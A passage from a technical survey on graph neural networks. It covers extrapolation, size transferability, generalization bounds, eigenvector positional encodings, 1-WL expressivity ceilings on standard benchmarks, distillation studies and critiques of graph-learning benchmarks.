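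Xu and colleagues generalize this into a hypothesis called linear algorithmic alignment, which is that a network extrapolates well if its architecture or input features already contain the nonlinear steps of an algorithm for the task, so that its MLPs have only linear functions left to learn. They prove it for one task, in which a one-layer network with a maximum readout finds the largest degree in a graph. The proof requires varied training graphs, and the theorem does not apply if every training graph is regular, because each graph's largest and smallest degrees are then equal.

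In experiments, networks that took a maximum or minimum where the task requires one extrapolated far better than networks that used sums, both at finding the largest degree and at finding shortest paths. The difference was much smaller within the training range. For shortest paths, networks trained on graphs of intermediate density had the lowest errors.

Changing the input can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave each edge the feature $m_v(x_v-x_u)/\|x_v-x_u\|^3$, the pull of body $v$ on body $u$ up to a constant. This feature adds no information beyond the masses and positions, but with it the network has to learn only linear functions. The network extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances as a result. The method requires someone to know the formula or the algorithm in advance.

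### Networks with a limit

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, give general conditions under which a fixed network transfers between graphs of different sizes. The first, compatibility, requires the network to give equivalent outputs for a small graph and any larger graph that counts as the same object. For dense graphs, they count a graph as the same object after every node is replaced by the same number of copies. Doubling the nodes of a triangle, for example, gives six nodes with four neighbours each. If every node has the value 1, a sum over neighbours rises from 2 to 4, but that sum divided by the number of nodes stays at 2/3. Networks that use ordinary sums are therefore incompatible with this way of enlarging a graph. The second condition, continuity, requires similar outputs for graphs that are close in a suitable distance, such as the cut distance.

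Under both conditions, with continuity in its Lipschitz form, if a graph with $n$ nodes lies within $R(n)$ of its limit, the outputs for sizes $n$ and $m$ differ by at most a constant times $R(n)+R(m)$. For learning, Levin and colleagues add this idea to the covering argument. Suppose the $N$ training graphs all have $n$ nodes and are random samples from limit objects. Let $\mu_n$ be their distribution, including labels, and $\mu$ that of the limits. The training loss then differs from the expected loss on the limits by at most

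$$C\big(r+W_1(\mu_n,\mu)\big)+M\sqrt{2r^2\ln2+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ contains the Lipschitz constants of the network and the loss, $M$ is the largest loss, and $r$ shrinks with $N$ at a rate that depends on covering numbers. The new term is the Wasserstein distance $W_1(\mu_n,\mu)$. More training graphs do not reduce it, but larger ones do. The other terms inherit the huge covering numbers of dense graph limits, so the bound explains what matters but gives no useful value.

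A network that transfers to larger graphs can still be inaccurate. Levin and colleagues trained networks on 50-node graphs to compute a weighted density of triangles at each node, then tested them on graphs with up to 2,000 nodes. The outputs of a network that stores vectors for pairs of nodes diverged on large graphs, even after normalization. An MPNN met both conditions for transfer but performed worse than a new architecture designed to meet them while being more expressive. On sets of points, maximum aggregation worked best for finding the largest distance from the origin, and mean aggregation worked best for estimating statistics of the underlying distribution.

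### A finite training set for every size

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove guarantees for every graph, not just for most graphs from a distribution. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- For some distance, finitely many balls of any given radius cover all inputs, including arbitrarily large graphs.
- Every network in the class is Lipschitz in this distance, with a bound $B_\theta$ that one can compute from its weights.
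- Networks whose bound does not exceed a known value $B^*$ can approximate the target function $f^*$ to any accuracy, and $f^*$ itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most $B^*$.

The training set consists of the centres of a cover with radius $r$, and the loss includes a penalty for $B_\theta>B^*$. Every input $x$ then lies within $r$ of some training input $x_i$, so

$$|f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)|\le B_\theta r+|f_\theta(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+B^*r.$$

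For example, with $B^*=1$, $r=0.04$ and 1,000 training inputs, an average training error below 0.00001 means that no single training error exceeds 0.01 and the error on any graph is at most about 0.09. The small radius ensures no input is far from the training set, and the penalty excludes networks that fit the training set but change steeply beyond it.

The theorem applies to MPNNs with mean, minimum, maximum or suitably normalized sum aggregation. It does not apply to MPNNs with ordinary sum aggregation on graphs of unbounded degree. These networks can compute degrees, and the complete graphs have infinitely many different degrees. If degree is Lipschitz in some distance, these graphs are all at least a fixed distance apart, so finitely many small balls cannot cover them. The theorem's conditions therefore fail, but learning may still be possible.

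The cover can be very hard to construct, but for shortest paths Wittig and colleagues give an explicit training set. To learn $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford, $K+1$ path graphs are enough for a network with exactly $K$ layers and minimum aggregation. The loss includes a penalty, which is a weighted sum of the absolute values of the network's weights. If the total loss is within $\varepsilon<1/2$ of its minimum, the network's error on every $K$-step distance $x$, in any graph, is at most $\varepsilon(x+1)$. An earlier result by Nerem and colleagues needed more training graphs and a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly. In the new theorem, however, the edge lengths in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with $K$, and nothing guarantees that gradient descent gets close to the minimum.

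In experiments with two and three steps, training usually got close enough. The table shows average test errors for one mixed set of test graphs.

| Network and penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted absolute values | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Unweighted absolute values | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| $\ell_2$ norm | 0.0336 | 0.0343 | 0.0369 |
| Source node not marked | 0.839 | 0.837 | 0.822 |

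The error does not grow with graph size, and the weighted penalty works best. Results with the $\ell_2$ norm varied widely between the three runs. The network cannot represent the answer unless the source node is marked. The test is easier than one might expect from the graph sizes, because a distance within three steps depends only on nodes at most three edges away. The true shortest path in a large graph may need many more steps than the network has layers. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) studies networks that reuse their layers, with bounds that separate how far information travels from how accurate each update is.

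*Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for choosing which facilities to open. The architecture, training set and penalty may all depend on the size parameter $n$. Nerem and colleagues distinguish such results from approximation by a single network at all sizes, which is necessary for practical use on larger graphs.

Other optimization problems depend on the whole graph. The maximum cut problem is to split the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Le and Weber prove that, for graphs of bounded degree, a fixed number of features determines the largest share of edges that can be cut, to a given accuracy, whatever the size of the graph. Each feature is the optimal value of a simple score over all ways to label the nodes.

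These features can fail if the objective also penalizes groups of unequal size. An expander is a sparse graph in which every set of up to half the nodes has many edges to the rest. One expander and two separate copies of it have the same features. But the two copies split into equal halves without cutting any edge, while every equal split of the single expander cuts a fixed share of its edges. No network that uses only these features can give the correct answer for both graphs. The problem disappears for large planar graphs of bounded degree, which break into small pieces when a few edges are removed.

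### How many eigenvectors to use

Many architectures add positional encodings, which describe where a node lies in the graph. A common choice is the node's entries in $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix such as the adjacency matrix. These entries can separate nodes that colour refinement leaves with the same colour. In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how these encodings affect transfer between graphs of different sizes and origins.

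For two graphs that come from graphons, they bound the difference between a fixed network's outputs by a constant times

$$(1+C_k)\,(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_{\text{graphon}}+\varepsilon_2),\qquad C_k\propto\sqrt k\,\max_{\ell\le k}\frac1{\gamma_\ell}.$$

The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure how far each graph lies from its graphon, and shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The middle term compares the two graphons and does not shrink as the graphs grow. The number $\gamma_\ell$ is the gap between the $\ell$-th eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.

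Small gaps between eigenvalues make eigenvectors unstable. A matrix with 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the zeros to 0.05 rotates the eigenvectors by about 3 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 1.01, the same change rotates them by 42 degrees. Using more eigenvectors gives the network more information, but it can also introduce smaller gaps, giving two similar graphs very different encodings.

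Zhu and colleagues tested this trade-off on eight classes of synthetic graphs, each sampled from its own graphon. Training graphs had 128 to 1,024 nodes, and test graphs had up to 2,048. Test error was lowest at an intermediate $k$. The network could not separate the classes with too few eigenvectors, and its error rose again with too many, most clearly on the graphs with 2,048 nodes. A GIN showed the same pattern. The best $k$ probably depends on these graphons, which have only a few large eigenvalues. The remaining eigenvalues lie close together, so their eigenvectors are unstable and add little information about the class.

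An encoding based on the space spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors also got worse as $k$ grew. In theory, this space should be more stable than the individual eigenvectors, because the gaps between the first $k$ eigenvalues do not matter. Zhu and colleagues note that their encoding contained trainable parts, which the theorem does not cover, and that their graphs lacked the clusters of eigenvalues for which the theory predicts an advantage.

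They found a second optimum in the choice of training sizes. With a fixed budget of 100,000 nodes, the total test error was lowest for a mixture of sizes. That budget allows about 780 graphs with 128 nodes or about 98 with 1,024. Moving it towards larger graphs soon brought the error on 2,048-node graphs close to zero, but the error on smaller graphs rose because the network was trained on too few of them.

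## Expressive power and accuracy on benchmarks, 2019–2026

An MPNN can fit a dataset perfectly only if colour refinement separates every pair of graphs with different labels. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) tested this condition on eleven datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks.

### How much colour refinement separates

Zopf ran colour refinement on each dataset, grouped the graphs with equal colour counts, and found the most common label in each group. An MPNN has to give all graphs in a group the same label, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of graphs that have their group's most common label.

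The table shows nine of the datasets, in percent. A copy is an isomorphic graph elsewhere in the dataset, and a graph counts as separated if colour refinement distinguishes it from all graphs except its copies. The last column is the test accuracy of a three-layer GCN, which Chen, Bian and Sun (2019) measured in *Are Powerful Graph Neural Nets Necessary?*

| Dataset | Graphs without a copy | Separated, 3 rounds | Ceiling, 0 rounds | Ceiling, 3 rounds | GCN test accuracy |
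|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 87 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 100 | 87.2 |
| NCI1 | 97 | 100 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 83.7 |
| PROTEINS | 94 | 100 | 91.9 | 99.7 | 75.7 |
| ENZYMES | 98 | 100 | 81.3 | 100 | 66.5 |
| D&D | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79.1 |
| COLLAB | 78 | 100 | 60.7 | 98.0 | 81.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 42 | 100 | 60.6 | 88.6 | 73.3 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 19 | 100 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 100 | 100 | 55.2 | 100 | 56.8 |

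Three rounds separate all non-isomorphic graphs in every dataset except MUTAG, and one round is enough in eight of the eleven datasets. On MUTAG, one round separates only 32 percent of the molecules, but the accuracy ceiling is 95.7 percent because most of the molecules it cannot tell apart share a class label. Removing the node labels lowers the three-round ceilings slightly, to 96.8 percent on MUTAG and 97.5 percent on PROTEINS.

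The ceilings on the two IMDB datasets are low because the datasets contain copies of the same graph with different labels, not because colour refinement (1-WL) is weak. No network that ignores the numbering of the nodes can exceed 63.3 percent on IMDB-MULTI, however expressive it is. The GCN's test accuracy is 12 to 43 points below the ceiling on every dataset, so something other than the 1-WL limit is limiting its accuracy.

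Training does not always reach the ceiling either. Zopf measured how well single-layer models could fit the datasets. An MLP given the colour counts came within 0.1 points of the one-round ceiling on ten of the eleven datasets. A GIN fitted 99.3 percent of NCI1 but only 88.1 percent of NCI109, a similar collection of molecules, and 76.2 percent of COLLAB. A graph attention network fitted 51.0 percent of IMDB-BINARY, close to guessing. Its attention weights add up to 1, so if all nodes start with the same vector, they keep the same vector. The GIN's 100 percent on MUTAG looks wrong because it exceeds the one-round ceiling of 95.7 percent, so that network must have had more information than the calculation assumes.

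Zopf concludes that limited expressive power does not hold MPNNs back in practice, and that the better results of more expressive networks must have other causes. The second conclusion goes too far. If every graph has its own colour counts, the ceiling is 100 percent even for random labels. The ceiling therefore shows whether a network can memorize the dataset, not whether it can express the rule behind the labels. For example, if every graph in a dataset has a different number of nodes, an MPNN can fit labels that record whether each graph contains a triangle, but no MPNN can detect triangles in all graphs. In the margin experiments of Franks and colleagues, marking the relevant patterns raised test accuracy even where colour refinement already separated the graphs.

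*Graphtester* (2023) extends these upper limits on accuracy to other tasks, such as labelling single nodes. A graph neural network always makes the same prediction for two nodes with exactly the same surroundings, so its accuracy stays below 100 percent when such nodes have different labels.

### Equal power, unequal accuracy

Two methods that separate the same graphs can differ widely in accuracy. Morris and Rattan compared the 1-WL kernel, which colours nodes, with the 2-WL kernel, which colours pairs of nodes. Both kernels measure the similarity of two graphs by their colour counts, and in Morris and Rattan's numbering, both tests separate the same graphs. But the 1-WL kernel scored 84.2 percent on NCI1 and 50.7 percent on ENZYMES, while the 2-WL kernel scored 67.1 and 36.7 percent.

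Morris and Rattan also tested stronger versions of 2-WL. The global version replaces one node of a pair with any other node and records whether the old and new nodes are neighbours. The local version replaces a node only with one of its neighbours. An extended local version is as powerful as the global one. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Version | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
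| ENZYMES | Global | 91.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| | Local | 98.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| | Extended local | 99.5 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| IMDB-BINARY | Global | 83.8 | 68.1 | 15.7 |
| | Local | 83.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| | Extended local | 95.1 | 75.7 | 19.4 |
| IMDB-MULTI | Global | 57.6 | 47.9 | 9.7 |
| | Local | 59.9 | 50.2 | 9.7 |
| | Extended local | 86.5 | 62.5 | 24.0 |

On ENZYMES, the extended local version is 15 points more accurate than the global one on test graphs, although the two are equally expressive. Morris and Rattan suggest that the local versions do better because smaller neighbourhoods produce new colours more slowly. If almost every pair in a graph has a colour that occurs in no other graph, the kernel provides no similarity to learn from.

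The extended version's results on IMDB-MULTI conflict with Zopf's ceiling of 63.3 percent, which means that any method that ignores node numbering misclassifies at least 551 of the 1,500 graphs. Holding out a fifth of the graphs removes at most 300 of these errors, so at least 251 remain among the other 1,200 and training accuracy cannot exceed 79 percent. The extended version reports 86.5 percent. Either the ceiling is wrong or the kernel's implementation used information it should not have used, in which case its test accuracy of 62.5 percent is also unreliable. The ceiling on ENZYMES is 100 percent, so this problem does not affect the comparison there.

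Neural versions of these methods give better evidence for expressive power. The table lists mean absolute errors on two large molecular datasets, ZINC and ALCHEMY.

| Network | ZINC | ALCHEMY |
|---|---|---|
| GIN with bond features | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| 2-WL network | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| Stronger global version | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| Local version | 0.045 | 0.083 |

The stronger global network had half the GIN's error on ZINC. On ALCHEMY, moving from nodes to pairs lowered the error by 0.010 without distinguishing any more graphs, and the stronger version lowered it by another 0.013, so at most about half of the improvement can come from greater expressive power. The GIN took about a fifth of the local network's time on ZINC. Unlike the global kernels, the global networks showed little overfitting.

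More recent work has found accurate networks with less expressive power than message passing. A random-walk network samples walks through the graph and feeds the sequence of visited nodes to a sequence model. In *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) prove that such networks match the power of MPNNs if they receive all walks up to the length needed to cover every edge. If the walks miss part of the graph, the networks distinguish strictly fewer graphs than MPNNs. Even so, they report that random-walk networks have clearly outperformed existing GNNs on molecules and proteins. A likely reason is that sequence models carry information over long distances, which MPNNs do poorly.

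Better coverage still helped. Ito and colleagues replaced the walks with random depth-first searches, each of which visits every node and misses only some edges that close cycles. For a graph with $|E|$ edges and maximum degree $D$, the searches together cover every edge with probability at least $1-\delta$ if their number is at least

$$\frac{\ln(|E|/\delta)}{\ln\big(D/(D-1)\big)}.$$

A molecule with 33 bonds and $D=4$ needs 23 searches for 95 percent confidence. The new networks have more expressive power than random-walk networks and were also consistently more accurate on molecular and protein benchmarks. They matched the random-walk networks' accuracy with up to 16 times fewer sequences.

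### Learning from a stronger network

Knowledge distillation tests more directly whether a weaker architecture could have done as well. One trains a teacher network on the labels, then trains a student to reproduce its outputs. *Is Expressivity Essential for the Predictive Performance of Graph Neural Networks?* (Jogl, Welke and Gärtner, 2024) used highly expressive GNNs as teachers and less expressive ones as students. Distillation greatly reduced the performance gap between them. Because distillation does not let a student separate any more graphs, Jogl and colleagues conclude that most of the original gap cannot be due to expressive power.

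The argument shows that the weaker architecture can *represent* a good predictor for these data, but not that it would learn this predictor from the labels alone. The expressive teacher may still have been necessary for learning it.

*Linear GCNs Need Better Bias, Not More Expressive Power* (2026) studies networks that spread features linearly, with sum aggregation, and apply an MLP at the end. A suitable linear transformation before the sum can preserve the multiset of neighbours, which makes these networks as expressive as colour refinement. They often failed to generalize when trained from scratch, but matched the best graph-learning methods when they learned from more complex GNN teachers.

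The paper attributes the difference to implicit bias, the tendency of training to favor some functions that fit the data over others. Both training methods search the same hypothesis class, so a VC bound has the same complexity term for both networks, even though only one generalizes well.

An older experiment had been more favourable to linear diffusion. In 2019, Chen and colleagues computed each node's degree $d$ and the features after zero to three rounds of GCN diffusion, and put them side by side:

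$$X^G=[\,d,\;X,\;SX,\;S^2X,\;S^3X\,].$$

Their graph feature network (GFN) applies the same MLP to every row, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second MLP. It uses the edges only to prepare the features, so the network itself passes no messages. Trained from scratch, it averaged 79.8 percent accuracy on five biological datasets and 62.7 percent on five social datasets, compared with 78.4 and 62.5 percent for a GCN. Replacing the MLPs with a single linear layer reduced the GFN's averages to 69.5 and 58.4 percent.

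The GCN usually fitted the training data better than the GFN, but did no better on test graphs. When Chen and colleagues trained both networks on 10 to 100 percent of 11,929 Reddit threads, the networks' accuracies at the best epoch remained almost identical as the amount of data grew. They suggest that linear diffusion may suit these datasets, or that the datasets are too simple for a more complex model to do better. The newer paper's failures when training from scratch may reflect harder tasks or different input features.

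### Networks that ignore the edges

Some benchmarks hardly require graph structure. Zopf cites a 2020 comparison by Federico Errica and others as evidence that classifiers can do well without it. Chen and colleagues provide a controlled version of this comparison. Without added features, their GFN uses only the nodes' own features. With degrees added, its input also includes how many neighbours each node has, but not which ones. The GCN has the same design and training but passes messages. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

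| Dataset | No edges | Message passing | Degrees only | Degrees and message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.2 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
| NCI1 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 83.2 |
| PROTEINS | 74.9 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| D&D | 78.7 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| ENZYMES | 74.7 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| COLLAB | 31.6 | 39.7 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 50.0 | 51.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 33.3 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 50.3 |

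Once the node degrees are known, message passing greatly improves accuracy only on NCI1. On the social network datasets, which have no node features, degrees alone give almost the full accuracy. On PROTEINS and D&D, the network without edges is within two points of the best result in its row. Maskey and colleagues also found that methods without graph structure outperformed graph-based ones on PROTEINS.

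On ENZYMES, adding degrees lowered accuracy by 5 points for the GFN and 8 for the GCN. Overfitting to the structure could explain this, though results on this dataset typically vary by 5 to 7 points between test folds. All values in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose the training epoch with the best average accuracy on the same folds they report.

In principle, a GNN can ignore a graph that carries no information. If a layer has separate weights for a node and its neighbours, setting the neighbours' weights to zero removes the graph's influence. But training may not find this solution. *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (Morris, Frasca and colleagues, 2024) reports that Maya Bechler-Speicher and others found GNNs performing suboptimally on tasks that node features alone can solve.

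A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose each label is a linear function of the sum of a graph's node features, with weights $w^*$, so the edges are irrelevant. A one-layer network applies weights $w_1$ to each node's own features and $w_2$ to those of its neighbours, and sums the results over all nodes. If every node in the training graphs has three neighbours, each feature vector is counted once with $w_1$ and three times with $w_2$. Every solution of $w_1+3w_2=w^*$ fits perfectly, including the correct one, $w_1=w^*$ and $w_2=0$. As in the edge-counting example, however, gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest weights that fit, $w_1=0.1w^*$ and $w_2=0.3w^*$. On graphs in which every node has five neighbours, this network's output is $0.1+5\times0.3=1.6$ times the correct value.

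In a thesis on how GNNs learn, Sousa Gomes (2025) developed a method to separate the effects of structure and features. GCNs did best when the two were aligned in particular ways, and more complex architectures were not generally better.

### Fitting random labels

Training on random labels tests how much a network can memorize. Maskey and colleagues randomized the labels in Mutagenicity, and the training loss still reached zero.

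Such a result limits every bound that depends only on the architecture and the unlabelled graphs. Such a bound has the same value for the true labels as for uniformly random binary labels. If the network can fit the random labels, its training error is 0 and its expected error is one half, so the bound on the gap between them cannot be much below one half for the true labels either.

By Zopf's counts, about 97 percent of the molecules in NCI1 have no duplicate in the dataset, and three rounds of colour refinement distinguish them all. A sufficiently wide MPNN can therefore assign these molecules any combination of labels. The network's empirical Rademacher complexity on NCI1 is at least 0.97, so the Rademacher bound is vacuous. Tighter estimates of the complexity cannot help, because the true value is this large.

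Duplicate graphs lower the complexity bound on IMDB-BINARY. Of its 1,000 graphs, 420 are unique and the rest each have at least one duplicate, so there are at most 710 different graphs. The bound $\sqrt{p/N}$ from *Rademacher Meets Colors* is therefore at most 0.84, compared with 0.99 on NCI1. But many duplicates have conflicting labels, which makes the task harder, and the GCN is less accurate on IMDB-BINARY than on NCI1.

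Bounds can avoid the problem if they depend on the labels, as the kernel bound of Du and colleagues does, or on the trained network's margins or weights. Networks that fit random labels may need larger weights or have smaller margins than networks that fit the true labels, and the bound can then differ between the two cases.

### Benchmarks and a joint theory

Many of the standard datasets are too small to rank architectures reliably. Chen and colleagues list accuracies on PROTEINS for 13 methods, including kernels, GNNs and a purely linear model. All lie between 74.7 and 77.4 percent, as does the GFN without edges. For a method that classifies 75 percent of the 1,113 proteins correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±2.5 points. For 90 percent accuracy on the 188 molecules of MUTAG, it is about ±4.3 points. Comparisons on the same graphs are somewhat more precise than these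 intervals suggest, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one architecture is better than another.

Results on the same dataset may also come from different inputs. On ENZYMES, Morris and Rattan report about 39 percent accuracy for GINs, while Chen and colleagues' GCN reached 66 to 75 percent. Chen and colleagues gave their networks 18 continuous features per node besides the three node labels, which probably explains much of the difference.

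In *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues also object to the choice of tasks. They argue that current benchmarks favour narrow domains such as two-dimensional molecular graphs over areas where graph learning could have more impact, including combinatorial optimization, databases and chip design. This criticism also applies to the evidence on expressive power, because if most benchmarks contain small molecules that colour refinement already separates, they cannot show how much the 1-WL limit matters in other domains.

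In a 2024 position paper on the theory of graph learning, Morris and colleagues call for a theory that treats expressive power, generalization and optimization together. They note that several architectures have exactly the power of colour refinement but perform differently, and that the best one varies from task to task. In some studies, GNNs with random weights outperform trained ones. A theory that only describes which graphs an architecture can separate does not explain these findings.

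They criticize existing generalization bounds for predicting that more expressive models generalize worse, when such models often generalize better in practice. They argue that work on optimization has relied on linear activations or infinitely wide networks, or has neglected graph structure. Experiments in theoretical papers mostly use small, outdated datasets, often without enough tuning to show whether a new method beats a well-tuned older one. They add that chemists and other specialists rarely use higher-order networks.

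Morris and colleagues propose a common set of benchmarks that covers different kinds of graphs, dataset sizes and shifts between training and test data. It would also control for parameter count and running time, so that a more expressive network could not score higher merely by being larger. For theoretical work, they suggest asking how far apart a network places two graphs instead of whether it separates them, and studying the graphs that occur in practice. Most molecules, for example, have planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, and testing planar graphs for isomorphism is much easier than the general problem. The margin and clustering bounds and the distances between graphs address parts of this programme, but the failures of linear GCNs trained from scratch show that much still depends on optimization.

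*Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) argues for defining and measuring expressive power through benchmarks instead of the 1-WL test. *What Expressivity Theory Misses* (2025) argues that real tasks rarely need more expressive power than the 1-WL test captures, and introduces message passing complexity, a continuous measure of how hard a task is for a given architecture. The measure accounts for over-squashing, in which information from many nodes has to fit into a few vectors. In a binary tree of depth ten, for example, the root's vector has to hold whatever the task requires from 1,024 leaves. An injective aggregation preserves all of this information in theory, but a trained network with vectors of limited size may not. The measure also identifies tasks that an architecture cannot solve, and its predictions correlated with the performance of trained networks on a range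 of basic graph tasks.

None of these measures yet replaces trial and error in choosing a network. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, August 2026) describes more than 200 architectures in terms of seven shared components. This system shows where two architectures differ, but the paper still treats choosing the best one for a given dataset as an unsolved empirical problem.
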